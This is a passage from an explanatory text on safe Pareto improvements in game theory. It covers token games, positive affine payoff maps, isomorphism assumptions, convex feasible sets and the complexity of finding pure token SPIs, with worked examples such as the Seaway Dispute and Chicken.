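
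These results are evidence that agents are more willing to delegate to a mediator that doesn't punish, and that they do better on average if they delegate. They can't show that every agent did at least as well as it would have without a mediator, which is what an SPI requires. In Cleanup, if both agents delegated, the Pareto Mediator followed a joint strategy trained to maximise their total reward, without comparing the result with the agents' own plans.

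The Pareto Mediator's guarantee refers to the actions that the players submit knowing what the mediator will do. In the Prisoner's Dilemma this makes no difference, because the players defect with or without the mediator, so both do better than they would have by default.

Replacing outcomes one by one does change play in Symmetric Chicken. If both drivers delegate and submit Dare, the mediator chooses an outcome with the highest total payoff, but (5, 1), (1, 5) and (3, 3) all add up to 6, and the rule doesn't specify which to choose. If the mediator chooses (3, 3), the delegating drivers face the game without the crash, in which Dare strictly dominates Swerve. Both submit Dare, and a driver who would have won 5 by default gets 3. The mediator has still kept its guarantee, because the submitted actions would have led to a crash. The result about equilibria also holds, because the total is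 still 6, but it protects only the total and not each player's share. If the mediator chooses (5, 1) instead, Player 1 always dares and gets 5, while Player 2 gets 1, even if Player 2 would have won by default.

A driver can also refuse to delegate, which brings back the threat of a crash. If Player 2 expects Player 1 to dare without delegating, Player 2 gets 1 from swerving and −9 from daring, just as in the original game. The outcomes where one driver dares and the other swerves are therefore still equilibria, along with the new one where both delegate and dare. Even with a mediator, the drivers may still disagree about who will back down.

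## Which payoff changes preserve comparisons of expected utility

A mediator that only makes conflict less costly gives the players more reason to risk it. To keep their incentives unchanged, the mediator has to adjust all the payoffs together. It can do this safely by multiplying all of a player's payoffs by the same positive number *m* and then adding the same constant *b* to each. This is a positive affine change: new payoff = *m* × old payoff + *b*. Each player can have a different *m* and *b*.

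### The token game

Sauerberg and Oesterheld apply such a change through a token game, in which the players announce labels instead of acting. For the Seaway Dispute, it works as follows:

1. The countries agree on two labels, Token PA and Token PN, and on a rule that assigns an outcome of the original game, or a lottery over its outcomes, to each of the four combinations of labels. They bind themselves to carry out whatever the rule prescribes.
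2. Each country privately writes one of the labels on a piece of paper.
3. They turn over the papers at the same time and read off the token outcome.
4. They carry out the assigned outcome, drawing it by lottery if the rule calls for one.

Because step 2 is secret, the countries choose simultaneously, as in the original game. If Country 2 could see Country 1's paper before writing its own, Country 1 could write Token PN and leave Country 2 to choose between backing down and conflict.

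The labels mean nothing by themselves. A country doesn't send its navy by writing "Token PN", and the label matters only because of what the rule attaches to it. The payoffs of the token game are the countries' expected utilities from what they will then carry out:

| What the countries write | Payoffs of the matching outcome in the reduced game | Payoffs in the token game |
|---|---|---|
| Both write Token PA | 2, 2 | 3.2, 3.2 |
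| Only Country 1 writes Token PN | 5, 0 | 5, 2 |
| Only Country 2 writes Token PN | 0, 5 | 2, 5 |
| Both write Token PN | −10, −10 | −4, −4 |

Each payoff in the token game is 0.6*v* + 2, where *v* is the matching payoff in the reduced game. A payoff map is a rule that assigns a new payoff profile to each payoff profile of the reduced game.

This map never lowers a payoff, because 0.6*v* + 2 equals *v* + 0.4(5 − *v*). Each payoff moves 40% of the way towards 5, the highest payoff in the reduced game. A country that wins the standoff gains nothing, one that backs down gains 2, and each country gains 6 if both would have sent their navies.

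The token game still has a bad outcome. If both countries write Token PN, the lottery that gives each an expected utility of −4 includes a 50% chance of a real war. The mediator could arrange something better, such as 3.5 each, but then both would always write Token PN. The mediator therefore has to keep the risk of war in the right proportion to the other payoffs.

Token games also avoid the main difficulty with assigned utilities, which is convincing others that a representative is pursuing them. The token payoffs are the players' true utilities for what will follow, so the original players can take part themselves and be as selfish as usual.

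### Why a positive affine change keeps every comparison

Suppose a player thinks that the others will play *s* with probability *p*(*s*). Write u(*a*, *s*) for the player's payoff from action *a* in that case. The expected utility of the action is

EU(*a*) = Σ *p*(*s*) u(*a*, *s*),

where the sum runs over everything the others might do. If the mediator changes each payoff u to *m*u + *b*, the expected utility becomes

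Σ *p*(*s*) [*m*u(*a*, *s*) + *b*] = *m* EU(*a*) + *b*.

The constant *b* comes through unchanged because the probabilities add up to 1. It therefore cancels when the player compares *a* with another action *a*′:

new difference = *m* × [EU(*a*) − EU(*a*′)].

Since *m* is positive, the new difference has the same sign as the old one, so a player who preferred *a* still prefers it, and a player who was indifferent still is. This holds for every belief, for any number of players, and for strategies that randomise between actions. If *m* were zero, the player would be indifferent between all actions, and if it were negative, every preference would be reversed.

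For example, suppose Country 1 thinks its rival will send its navy, or write Token PN in the token game, with probability *q*. In the original game:

- PA is worth 2(1 − *q*) + 0*q* = 2 − 2*q*
- PN is worth 5(1 − *q*) − 10*q* = 5 − 15*q*

The two are equal when 3 = 13*q*, so the dividing line is *q* = 3/13, or about 0.23. In the token game:

- Token PA is worth 3.2(1 − *q*) + 2*q* = 3.2 − 1.2*q*
- Token PN is worth 5(1 − *q*) − 4*q* = 5 − 9*q*

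These are equal when 1.8 = 7.8*q*, which is again *q* = 3/13. On either side of the line, the advantage of one action over the other is 60% of what it was:

| Chance that the rival plays PN or Token PN | PA | PN | Advantage of PN | Token PA | Token PN | Advantage of Token PN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.8 | 3.5 | 1.7 | 3.08 | 4.1 | 1.02 |
| 3/13 | 1.54 | 1.54 | 0 | 2.92 | 2.92 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1 | −2.5 | −3.5 | 2.6 | 0.5 | −2.1 |

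A 2025 preprint of the paper printed −5.5 instead of −4 for two token navies. The formula gives −4, as does the version that Sauerberg and Oesterheld published in March 2026. Using −5.5 would move the dividing line to about 0.19. A country that estimated *q* at 0.2 would then send its navy in the original game but write Token PA in the token game. If its rival was going to back down, the country would get 3.2 instead of 5. The same would happen if a mediator promised −4 but the players expected its lottery to deliver −5.5. Comparisons stay the same only if the mediator's expected payoffs exactly match the promised ones.

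Because the payoff change preserves all comparisons of expected utility, it also preserves everything about the game that depends only on them, including which actions dominate others and which strategies form a Nash equilibrium. The token game therefore has the same three equilibria as the reduced game. In the symmetric one, each country still chooses the navy with probability 3/13, and its expected payoff rises from 1.54 to 2.92. That is less than the 3.5 from a direct agreement on the even lottery, but the countries can accept the token game without both expecting to play the symmetric equilibrium.

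### Why other changes alter preferences over lotteries

A mediator can change comparisons of expected utility even if it keeps the outcomes in the same order from best to worst. For example, raising only the payoff for war, from −10 to −4, keeps that order but moves the dividing line from 3/13 to 3/7, just as a milder crash moved it in Symmetric Chicken.

Players who are unsure what others will do are choosing between lotteries, so an order over outcomes isn't enough. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in the 1940s that if a person's preferences over lotteries meet certain consistency conditions, some utility function represents them, in the sense that the person always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. This function is unique except for its zero point and unit, which can differ as they do between Celsius and Fahrenheit. Two utility functions represent the same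 preferences over all lotteries exactly when one is a positive affine transformation of the other.

The derivation above shows that positive affine changes preserve these preferences. To see why no other change does, take the best and worst outcomes for Country 1 in the reduced game, worth 5 and −10. Shared control is worth 2. Since

2 = 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × (−10),

Country 1 is indifferent between shared control and a lottery that gives it victory with probability 0.8 and war with probability 0.2. Any new payoffs that preserve its preferences must preserve this indifference, so the new payoff for shared control must be 0.8 times the new payoff for victory plus 0.2 times the new payoff for war. If victory is now worth 5 and war −4, shared control is worth 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × (−4) = 3.2, as in the token game. Backing down was originally worth 0, the same as a lottery with probability 2/3 of victory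 and 1/3 of war, so its new payoff must be 2.

The same argument works for any outcome *x* between a best outcome *B* and a worst outcome *W*. The player is indifferent between *x* and a lottery that gives *B* with probability

π = [u(*x*) − u(*W*)] / [u(*B*) − u(*W*)]

and *W* otherwise. The new utility function, call it w, must therefore satisfy

w(*x*) = w(*W*) + π [w(*B*) − w(*W*)].

Since π is a linear function of u(*x*), so is w(*x*). The slope *m* is the new payoff gap between *B* and *W* divided by the old gap, and it is positive because the player must still prefer *B* to *W*. A mediator can thus choose two numbers for each player, which determine all of that player's new payoffs.

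The argument applies to utilities, not to money. If a mediator added a million dollars to every outcome, a player might become more willing to take risks, because losing a given sum hurts less when one is richer. The change would then be positive affine in dollars but not in utilities.

### Shifts that depend on what the others do

However, a player in a game doesn't choose between all possible lotteries. Country 1 can choose between PA and PN, but it can't choose what Country 2 does. So preserving its reasons for action might require less than preserving all its preferences.

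*Game Transformations That Preserve Nash Equilibria or Best Response Sets* (Tewolde, 2021) determines exactly which entry-by-entry changes to a payoff table preserve all the Nash equilibria, or all the best responses, of every game with given numbers of players and actions. A best response is an action or randomised strategy that gives a player the highest expected utility against a given strategy of the others. A player's new payoff at an outcome may be any function of that player's old payoff there, and the function may differ between outcomes.

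Tewolde proved that the two requirements are equivalent, and that the only transformations that meet them have the form

new payoff = *m* × old payoff + *c*,

where *m* is positive and fixed for each player, while *c* may depend on what the other players do. Tewolde calls these positive affine transformations too, but they are a broader class than the changes described so far, in which the added constant is the same at every outcome.

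Such a shift does not change best responses. Suppose Country 1 receives a bonus of 3 whenever Country 2 sends its navy. If the chance of this is *q*, the bonus adds 3*q* to the expected utility of both PA and PN. Country 1 can't affect whether it receives the bonus, so it has no reason to change its action.

The other direction of the proof starts with a game in which every player but one gets the same payoff whatever happens. These players have no reason to avoid any strategy, so the equilibria are the strategy combinations in which the remaining player plays a best response. A transformation that always preserves equilibria must therefore preserve best responses. It also can't treat one of a player's actions differently from another, because that would give the player a new reason to choose one of them.

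The last step shows that the functions must be straight lines. Suppose a player thinks the others are equally likely to do *s* or *t*. If one action's payoff is higher than another's by some amount when they do *s*, and lower by the same amount when they do *t*, the player is indifferent between the two actions. To preserve this indifference, the transformation must turn the two equal gaps into equal gaps, wherever they lie on the payoff scale. An increasing function that keeps equal gaps equal everywhere is a straight line, and its slope must be the same whatever the others do.

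The theorem concerns transformations that work for every game, but a mediator needs only one that works for the game at hand. Some games allow many more transformations. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, raising the lone defector's payoff from 4 to 100 changes neither the best responses nor the equilibrium, because defecting was already dominant. The reduced Seaway Dispute allows fewer changes. PN yields 3 more than PA against an announcement and 10 less against a navy, so the probability of a navy at which the two are equally good stays at 3/13 only if the ratio of these gaps stays at 3 to 10. Only the changes in Tewolde's theorem preserve that ratio.

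Shifts that depend on the other players' actions would give the mediator many more payoff maps to choose from, but they preserve only a player's preferences between its own actions, not its preferences between outcomes. If we add 3 to each player's payoff in the Prisoner's Dilemma whenever the other player defects, mutual defection gives each player 5, more than anyone gets at any other outcome. Defecting is still dominant by the same margin, but the game is no longer a dilemma.

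In games with several equilibria, this can affect which of them the players choose. Take the reduced version of the Complicated Temptation Game, in which each player's robot works on one of two projects. If both work on Project 1, the players get (4, 2). If both work on Project 2, they get (2, 4), and if the robots choose different projects, the players get (1, 1). Now add 1.5 to Player 1's payoff whenever Robot 2 works on Project 2:

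| Player 1's payoff shifted | Robot 2 on Project 1 | Robot 2 on Project 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Robot 1 on Project 1** | 4, 2 | 2.5, 1 |
| **Robot 1 on Project 2** | 1, 1 | 3.5, 4 |

No payoff has fallen, and all the best responses are the same. Robot 1 should still choose Project 1 if Robot 2 does so with probability above 1/4. But before the change, the two projects were mirror images. Now the total payoff is higher and more equally split if both robots work on Project 2 than if both work on Project 1. If this leads the players to settle on Project 2 instead of Project 1, Player 1 gets 3.5 rather than 4.

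Oesterheld and Conitzer have the same worry about a bare commitment not to steal in the full version of this game. The standard in research on SPIs is therefore stricter than the one in Tewolde's theorem and allows only one constant per player.

Under that standard, two games are isomorphic if we can match their actions one to one so that each player's payoffs differ only by a positive affine change with a fixed *m* and *b*. Players then have matching preferences over all lotteries between outcomes, including those they can't bring about alone. Each player must also keep the same role. Some game theorists count two games as isomorphic if swapping the players turns one into the other, but Sauerberg and Oesterheld don't, because a player who would have won could then end up in the loser's place.

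### From preserved comparisons to preserved play

The calculations so far show that a country will make matching choices in both games if it has the same belief about its rival in both, but its beliefs could differ. Suppose Country 1 thinks that its rival will send its navy with probability 0.1 in the original game but write Token PN with probability 0.4 in the token game. Country 1 will then send its navy in the original game and write Token PA in the token game, even though the payoff changes preserve the comparison of expected utilities for any given belief.

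To close this gap, SPI research relies on its two assumptions about how players behave, which are, more exactly:

- **Dominated actions don't matter.** Players don't play strictly dominated actions, and removing such an action from a game doesn't change how they play it.
- **Players play isomorphic games isomorphically.** If two isomorphic games contain no strictly dominated actions, the outcome of one matches the outcome of the other under an isomorphism.

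Neither assumption specifies how the players will play any particular game with several surviving outcomes. Both concern the relation between the outcomes of two games. Oesterheld and Conitzer call a claim of this kind an outcome correspondence and write it as

G ~<sub>Φ</sub> G′.

Under the correspondence Φ, players who would reach outcome *a* in G would reach one of the outcomes in the set Φ(*a*) in G′. The set may contain a single outcome, which gives an exact prediction, or all the outcomes of G′, which gives no prediction. It may also be empty, which means the players would never reach *a* in G.

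We can chain such claims together. In the Seaway Dispute, the argument has two links:

1. By the first assumption, the countries play the original game as they would play the reduced game. The correspondence links each of the four surviving outcomes to itself and each of the other twelve to the empty set.
2. By the second assumption, they play the token game as they would play the reduced game, with Token PA in place of PA and Token PN in place of PN.

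Together, the links show that whatever the countries would have done in the original game, they will reach the matching outcome in the token game. Since every token outcome is at least as good for both countries as its match, and better for at least one of them, the token game is an SPI. Oesterheld and Conitzer proved that, leaving aside the requirement that someone must gain, one game is an SPI on another exactly when some outcome correspondence between them never makes a player worse off.

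In *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria*, Oesterheld and Conitzer chain together three versions of Chicken in the same way, first removing a dominated action and then applying the payoff map 2*x* + 4 to both players. They also show that if the assumptions can be any outcome correspondences, deciding whether one game is a safe improvement on another is co-NP-complete, so no known method solves every case quickly. But for assumptions like the two in the Chicken example, a few simple rules, such as chaining two correspondences or reversing one, are enough to derive every safe improvement that follows from them.

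According to Sauerberg and Oesterheld, one game can be an SPI on another in only two ways under the two assumptions. Either the reduced versions of the two games are isomorphic, with no payoff lower and at least one higher, or the SPI is a simple one that improves on every surviving outcome at once. When no simple SPI exists, as in the Seaway Dispute, a token game must therefore use a positive affine payoff map.

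### The case for treating isomorphic games alike

The first assumption is less controversial. The argument for the second starts from the uniqueness of utility. In the token game, a player who maximises expected utility cares only about how it ranks the lotteries it might face, and an isomorphism preserves that ranking. The player also knows that the others' rankings are unchanged. Any method of choosing that relies only on the players' actions and their preferences over lotteries must therefore give matching answers in the two games.

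This includes methods for forming beliefs. Sauerberg and Oesterheld argue that each player should expect the others to play an isomorphic game as they would have played the original, because the two games have the same strategic structure. A driver who believes, rightly or wrongly, that her rival always backs down should expect the rival to announce the label that corresponds to backing down.

The token game can be better than the original even though the choice of utility scale is arbitrary, because Sauerberg and Oesterheld measure a player's payoffs in all games on one scale. On that scale, Country 1 prefers 3.2 to 2. This preference matters when it decides whether to take part in the token game. Once the game begins, all its options are within that game, so the comparison with the original no longer affects its choice.

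### Labels, focal points and stakes

The second assumption fails if players respond to something that an isomorphism doesn't preserve, such as an action's name or what it physically involves. A government might hesitate to order warships into a strait but have no trouble writing "Token PN" on paper. If both governments are more willing to write Token PN than to send warships, they will write it in cases where at least one would have held back its navy, and the token game may leave one of them worse off.

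The definition of utility answers part of this objection. If a government hesitates because it dreads what might follow, the payoffs should already include that dread, and the lottery after two Token PNs can still lead to war. But if it hesitates because giving the order is itself unpleasant, the original payoff table left something out, and the two games weren't isomorphic. The mediator can also reduce the difference by keeping the original names, as Sauerberg and Oesterheld do in their example, and by having the same officials decide after the same briefings. This is easier in a token game than in the Demand Game, where "sending only a leader" had to stand in for "sending an army".

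Players may also coordinate on an outcome because it stands out. The economist Thomas Schelling called such outcomes focal points. Equal division is an obvious candidate, and a positive affine change can destroy it if the players have different values of *m* and *b*. Suppose the mediator applies 0.6*v* + 2 to Country 1's payoffs only:

| One-sided token game | Token PA | Token PN |
|---|---|---|
| **Token PA** | 3.2, 2 | 2, 5 |
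| **Token PN** | 5, 0 | −4, −10 |

Each country's dividing line is still at 3/13. Neither country's payoff is lower than before in any cell, and the mediator can deliver all four payoff profiles by lottery, so the two assumptions imply that this is an SPI. But two announcements no longer give the countries equal payoffs, and Country 1 seems to have much less to fear from a clash than Country 2 does. If both countries conclude from this that Country 1 will stand firm, Country 2 will back down and get 0, even if it would have won 5 in the original game.

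Real negotiators compare their payoffs all the time, even though strict expected utility theory doesn't treat different players' utilities as comparable. Under that theory, if one country loses 4 and another loses 10, we can't infer which suffers more, so neither should draw conclusions from the difference. But the payoffs often stand for money or territory, which negotiators can compare directly. A mediator can lower the risk from such comparisons by using the same map for both players when their positions are symmetric, as in the original token game.

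The third difficulty is that an affine change can raise or lower the stakes. In the token game, choosing the wrong action reduces a player's payoff by only 60% as much as in the original game. This makes no difference to a player who always picks the better action, however small its advantage. But people may think less carefully when less depends on their choice, and make more mistakes.

The logit model, which economists often use to describe imperfect choice, illustrates how much this could matter. In its simplest form, the odds of choosing one action over another are *e* raised to the power of the difference in their expected utilities. A country would choose PN in the original game with odds of *e*^(3 − 13*q*) to 1, and Token PN in the token game with odds of *e*^(0.6(3 − 13*q*)) to 1. If both countries choose this way and correctly anticipate each other, each sends its navy about 30%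 of the time in the original game and writes Token PN about 32% of the time in the token game. Adding a constant has no effect in this model, so the change comes entirely from multiplying by 0.6.

That is a small change, and both countries still do better on average, with an expected payoff of about 2.6 instead of 1.2. But the improvement is no longer safe in every case, because a country that would have won 5 may now get −4 if its rival has also written Token PN. The effect on play could be greater with a map that multiplies payoffs by a smaller number, or in a game with larger stakes.

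The second assumption is thus an idealisation. It is most plausible for careful players, for token games that resemble the original in their labels and setting, and for payoff maps that treat similar players alike. It is also much weaker than a theory of equilibrium selection. The countries need to know only that the same country would back down in both games, not which one.

### Games with more than one isomorphism

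Two games can be isomorphic in more than one way. Suppose two players each choose left or right and get 1 each if they choose the same side and 0 otherwise. A mediator offers a token game with the labels X and Y, in which the players get 3 each if they announce the same label and 1 each otherwise, so the payoff map is 2*v* + 1. Matching left with X and right with Y is an isomorphism, and so is matching left with Y and right with X. If both players would have chosen left, the second assumption doesn't determine whether they will both announce X or both announce Y.

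The choice of isomorphism doesn't affect the payoffs here, since the players get 3 each either way. Sauerberg and Oesterheld proved that all isomorphisms between two given games have the same effect on payoffs. Every isomorphism must match a player's best outcomes in one game with that player's best outcomes in the other, and likewise for the worst. These two points determine *m* and *b*, just as two points determine a straight line. An outcome's old payoff profile therefore determines its new one, whichever isomorphism the players follow. If a player gets the same payoff at every outcome, the two points coincide, but then the new payoff is also the same everywhere. So the mediator needs to check only one isomorphism to know whether any of them leaves a player worse off.

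This result requires all the players to follow the same isomorphism. Sauerberg and Oesterheld's version of the second assumption guarantees that they do, but *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* uses a weaker version, which requires only that each player's new action match the old one under some isomorphism. That isomorphism may differ from player to player, so two players who would both have gone left could announce X and Y. They would then get 1 each, the same as before, but under a map that gives lower payoffs, such as 2*v* + 0.5, they would get only 0.5 each.

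If the mediator gives the tokens familiar labels, such as "left" and "right" instead of X and Y, both players can see which match to use. In the Seaway Dispute, the match is clear even without such labels, because each country's highest payoff occurs at only one outcome of the reduced game. Token PN can correspond only to PN, and Token PA only to PA.

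## The feasible set and why its convexity matters

The mediator can keep the promises in a payoff map only if it can bring about every payoff profile the map assigns, so all of these profiles must lie in the feasible set. With joint lotteries, this set is the convex hull of the payoffs in the game table, the smallest convex set that contains them all. A set is convex if the line segment between any two of its points lies entirely within it.

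To see why lotteries produce a convex set, suppose the mediator can deliver two payoff profiles, *r* and *s*, each with its own lottery. It can then run the lottery for *r* with probability λ and the lottery for *s* otherwise. The two stages together amount to a single lottery over outcomes, with expected payoffs

λ*r* + (1 − λ)*s*.

As λ goes from 0 to 1, these payoffs cover the whole line from *s* to *r*.

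### The feasible set of the Seaway Dispute

If we plot Country 1's payoff horizontally and Country 2's vertically, the 16 cells of the Seaway table give only nine different points. The feasible set is a five-sided shape with corners at (10, −10), (8, −1), (−1, 8), (−10, 10) and (−50, −50). Its Pareto optimal profiles form the upper right edge, which runs from (10, −10) through (8, −1) and (−1, 8) to (−10, 10). All four surviving outcomes lie inside the shape, so each has a feasible Pareto improvement.

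By Carathéodory's theorem, the mediator can deliver any feasible profile in a game with *n* players using a lottery over at most *n* + 1 outcomes. In the Seaway Dispute, three outcomes are always enough.

Without lotteries, the mediator could reach only the nine separate points. If the countries randomised independently, they could reach more than these points but not the full shape. Tu and Juang (2017) prove in *The Payoff Region of a Strategic Game and Its Extreme Points* that the payoffs from independent mixing form a connected set with the same convex hull as the single outcomes. They add that this set "may be very far from convex".

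With the full claims in the Seaway Dispute, an even joint lottery between (FN, FA) and (FA, FN) gives each country 3.5 in expectation. If each country instead tosses its own coin to choose between FN and FA, all four combinations are equally likely, including the full-scale war at (−50, −50), and each country expects −10.25. More generally, if each country independently plays FN with probability *x* and FA otherwise, each expects 2 + 3*x* − 55*x*², which never exceeds about 2.04.

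No other independent mixing gives both countries 3.5. Their payoffs would have to add up to 7, which happens only at (FN, FA) and (FA, FN), so all the probability would have to be on these two cells. But if both cells have some probability, each country sometimes plays FN, and because they mix independently, they will sometimes both play it. Countries that act separately can therefore reach (8, −1) and (−1, 8), but no point on the line between them.

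Sauerberg and Oesterheld leave out token games that rely on independent mixing. Players who have agreed on a token game have already communicated a lot, so they may as well share a lottery. Sharing one gives them a larger set of payoffs that is also easier to compute with.

### Delivering the Seaway promises

The token game for the Seaway Dispute promises the payoffs 0.6*v* + 2. Sauerberg and Oesterheld give a lottery for each of the four promises:

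| What the countries write | Promised payoffs | Lottery over the original outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Both write Token PA | 3.2, 3.2 | 0.2 (PA, PA) + 0.4 (FN, FA) + 0.4 (FA, FN) |
| Only Country 1 writes Token PN | 5, 2 | ⅔ (FN, FA) + ⅓ (FA, FN) |
| Only Country 2 writes Token PN | 2, 5 | ⅓ (FN, FA) + ⅔ (FA, FN) |
| Both write Token PN | −4, −4 | ½ (PA, PA) + ½ (PN, PN) |

We can check these from the payoffs in the original table:

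- 0.2 × (2, 2) + 0.4 × (8, −1) + 0.4 × (−1, 8) = (3.2, 3.2)
- ⅔ × (8, −1) + ⅓ × (−1, 8) = (5, 2)
- ½ × (2, 2) + ½ × (−10, −10) = (−4, −4)

The promise of (2, 5) works like that of (5, 2), with the countries' roles reversed.

The mediator can deliver (5, 2) in only one way. The payoffs total 7, which requires a lottery between (FN, FA) and (FA, FN), and only the weights ⅔ and ⅓ give Country 1 exactly 5.

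The mediator can deliver (−4, −4) in more than one way. For example, it could start a full-scale war, worth (−50, −50), with a probability of about 14%, and otherwise run the even lottery worth (3.5, 3.5). This would give the same expected utilities as a 50% chance of the smaller war. Every lottery that delivers (−4, −4) carries some risk of war, because the payoffs in every outcome without war add up to at least 0.

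### What convexity contributes

The payoff map 0.6*v* + 2 moves each surviving outcome 40% of the way towards (5, 5). The mediator can't deliver (5, 5) itself, because those payoffs add up to 10. So a straight path from a surviving outcome to (5, 5) has to leave the feasible set somewhere:

| Default payoffs | Last feasible point on the way to (5, 5) | Share of the distance |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 2 | 3.5, 3.5 | 50% |
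| 5, 0 | 5, 2 | 40% |
| 0, 5 | 2, 5 | 40% |
| −10, −10 | 3.5, 3.5 | 90% |

Because the set is convex, every point on the line between the original outcome and the last feasible point towards the target is feasible too. If the mediator can move an outcome 40% of the way to the target, it can also move it 10% or 25% of the way. If the set had gaps, the mediator would have to check each distance separately. If the target itself were feasible, the mediator could move the outcome any fraction of the way there.

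Convexity also makes improvements possible when no single outcome is one. Compared with (5, 0), the outcome (8, −1) is worse for Country 2, and (−1, 8) is worse for Country 1. But the line between them passes through (5, 2), which gives Country 2 an extra 2 without making Country 1 worse off.

The last feasible points in the table are the payoffs that the default remapping gave the countries. A positive affine map can't move every outcome that far, because it has to move all of a player's payoffs by the same share of the distance to the target, (5, 5). The most constrained outcome therefore limits the mediator to 40% here. By convexity, that share is also feasible for the other outcomes. The token game already uses the full 40%.

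A positive common step exists because the game has finitely many outcomes. If each outcome can move some positive fraction of the way to the target, then all of them can move by the smallest of these fractions. This could fail in a game with infinitely many outcomes, such as one in which players can demand any share of a territory. If the outcomes could move at most 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on of the way, no positive step would be small enough for all of them.

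Payoff maps can be mixed in the same way as payoffs. In *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld show this by averaging two maps that each meet all the conditions for a token-game SPI. Each player's new *m* and *b* are averages of the old ones, so *m* is still positive. Each new payoff profile lies on the line segment between two feasible profiles, so it is feasible by convexity. Since neither map lowers anyone's payoff, their average doesn't either.

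The map that leaves every payoff unchanged is always feasible, although it improves nothing. Mixing it in equal parts with 0.6*v* + 2 gives 0.8*v* + 1, which turns (5, 0) into (5, 1) and (−10, −10) into (−7, −7). This is also an SPI, with half the gains of 0.6*v* + 2. Varying the proportions gives other SPIs, so a game with one SPI of this kind has infinitely many.

This kind of mixing also helps in the search for a payoff map. The conditions on the map are linear in *m*, *b* and the lottery probabilities, so a linear program can search all the possible maps at once. But a linear program can only require *m* to be at least 0, so its solution may have *m* equal to 0, which a positive affine map doesn't allow. Mixing in a little of the unchanged map makes *m* positive.

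For example, suppose a version of Symmetric Chicken also had an outcome worth (6, 6), in a part of the table that dominance eliminates. The program might assign (6, 6) to every surviving outcome. Mixing 90% of this map with 10% of the unchanged one turns an original payoff of *v* into 0.1*v* + 5.4. The crash is then worth 4.5 to each driver, and two Swerves are worth 5.7 each. If one driver dares and the other swerves, the first gets 5.9 and the second gets 5.5. Both drivers gain at each of these outcomes, and they compare Dare and Swerve as they did before.

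### Token games without lotteries

Sauerberg and Oesterheld call a token game pure if each token outcome leads to a single outcome of the original game. In a pure token game, players always get exactly the payoffs they were promised, but the mediator has far fewer payoffs to choose from.

In the Seaway Dispute, this rules out an SPI. No single outcome improves on (5, 0) or (0, 5), so the mediator must leave both as they are. This fixes Country 1's payoffs of 5 and 0, and a straight line that keeps two payoffs fixed keeps them all fixed. The same is true for Country 2. War therefore has to stay at (−10, −10), although many outcomes in the table are better for both countries. The game has no simple SPI either.

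The Complicated Temptation Game, in which two robots choose between two projects, does have a pure token SPI. By default, Robot 1 steals and Robot 2 controls access to the resource. The players can instead have the robots announce only a project, and agree on these outcomes:

| Announced projects | Default payoffs | Outcome carried out | New payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both announce Project 1 | 4, 2 | (R1, F1) | 5, 3 |
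| Both announce Project 2 | 2, 4 | (R2, F2) | 3, 5 |
| They announce different projects | 1, 1 | (R2, F1) | 2, 2 |

Each player gets exactly 1 more in every case, without a lottery.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld give an algorithm that finds such an SPI if one exists. It relies on the fact that two points determine a straight line:

1. Pick a few payoff profiles from the reduced game, so that every player whose payoffs vary has at least two different payoffs among them. With *n* players, *n* + 1 profiles are always enough.
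2. Assign each of these profiles a payoff profile from the original table. This fixes *m* and *b* for every player whose payoffs vary, unless the assignment doesn't fit a rising straight line, in which case it fails.
3. Use *m* and *b* to calculate the new payoffs for all the other surviving outcomes. Check that each new profile appears in the table, that no player loses and that someone gains.
4. If any check fails, try the next assignment. If all assignments fail, the game has no pure token SPI, apart from a possible simple one.

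In the Complicated Temptation Game, we can pick (4, 2) and (1, 1) in the first step. The table contains nine different payoff profiles, so there are 9 × 9 = 81 assignments to try. One of them turns (4, 2) into (5, 3) and (1, 1) into (2, 2), which adds 1 to both players' payoffs. The remaining profile, (2, 4), must then become (3, 5), which is in the table, so the assignment works.

For any fixed number of players, the running time is polynomial in the size of the table, but the exponent grows with the number of players. A game with ten players and two actions each has a table of 1,024 cells, and the algorithm might have to try up to 1,024¹¹ assignments, or about 10³³. Sauerberg and Oesterheld describe the running time in general as quasipolynomial, meaning it grows faster than any polynomial but much more slowly than an exponential function.

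The algorithm can also list every SPI it finds. The players can then compare these SPIs by any criterion, such as the smallest gain to any player. There is always a best one because a pure token game has only finitely many possible maps.

The quasipolynomial bound looks reassuring partly because payoff tables are so large. Each additional player at least doubles the number of cells, so even a slow algorithm can seem fast relative to the table. To separate the problem's difficulty from the table's size, Sauerberg and Oesterheld study the same problem without a table. The input is a list of original payoff profiles and a list of targets. They prove that it is NP-complete to decide whether some positive affine map turns each original profile into a target or leaves it unchanged, with no losses and at least one gain.

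Their proof shows that a fast method for finding payoff maps would also solve graph 3-colouring, a well-known NP-complete problem. The task is to give each dot in a network one of three colours so that no two linked dots have the same colour. The proof turns each dot into a player, and the colours into payoffs of 1, 2 and 3:

- For every pair of players, one original profile gives 1 to each of those two and 0 to everyone else.
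- For every pair, the targets give 1, 2 or 3 to each of those two and 0.5 to everyone else. If the two dots are linked, the list omits the targets that give both players the same number.

With at least five players, a map that improves anything must turn every 0 into 0.5, and each player's 1 into 1, 2 or 3. The number that replaces a player's 1 is the colour of that player's dot. Each player has only one *m* and *b*, so a dot has the same colour in every pair it belongs to. Linked dots get different colours because the list omits the targets in which their colours match. A suitable payoff map therefore exists exactly when the network has a 3-colouring.

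Sauerberg and Oesterheld also construct games that encode this problem. Finding a pure token SPI is therefore NP-complete if the input lists only the nonzero payoffs. For a game with many players, this list can be much shorter than the full table. With lotteries and a full table, a linear program finds an SPI in polynomial time for any number of players. Lotteries give the mediator infinitely many more options, but they make the search easier because they fill the gaps between the original options.

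### Safety in expectation and in realised payoffs

With a lottery, the mediator may draw an outcome that is worse for a country than the default. In the Seaway token game, the chances of this are:

| Default outcome | Chance that Country 1 ends up worse off | Chance that Country 2 ends up worse off |
|---|---|---|
| Both announce (2, 2) | 40% | 40% |
| Only Country 1 sends its navy (5, 0) | 33% | 67% |
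| Only Country 2 sends its navy (0, 5) | 67% | 33% |
| Both send their navies (−10, −10) | 0% | 0% |

Suppose Country 1 would have won the standoff and got 5, while Country 2 would have backed down and got 0. The mediator's lottery gives them expected utilities of 5 and 2, but Country 2 gets −1 two thirds of the time, and Country 1 gets −1 the other third of the time. Every draw therefore leaves one country worse off than it would have been by default. The mediator can't avoid this with a different lottery, because only one lottery delivers (5, 2).

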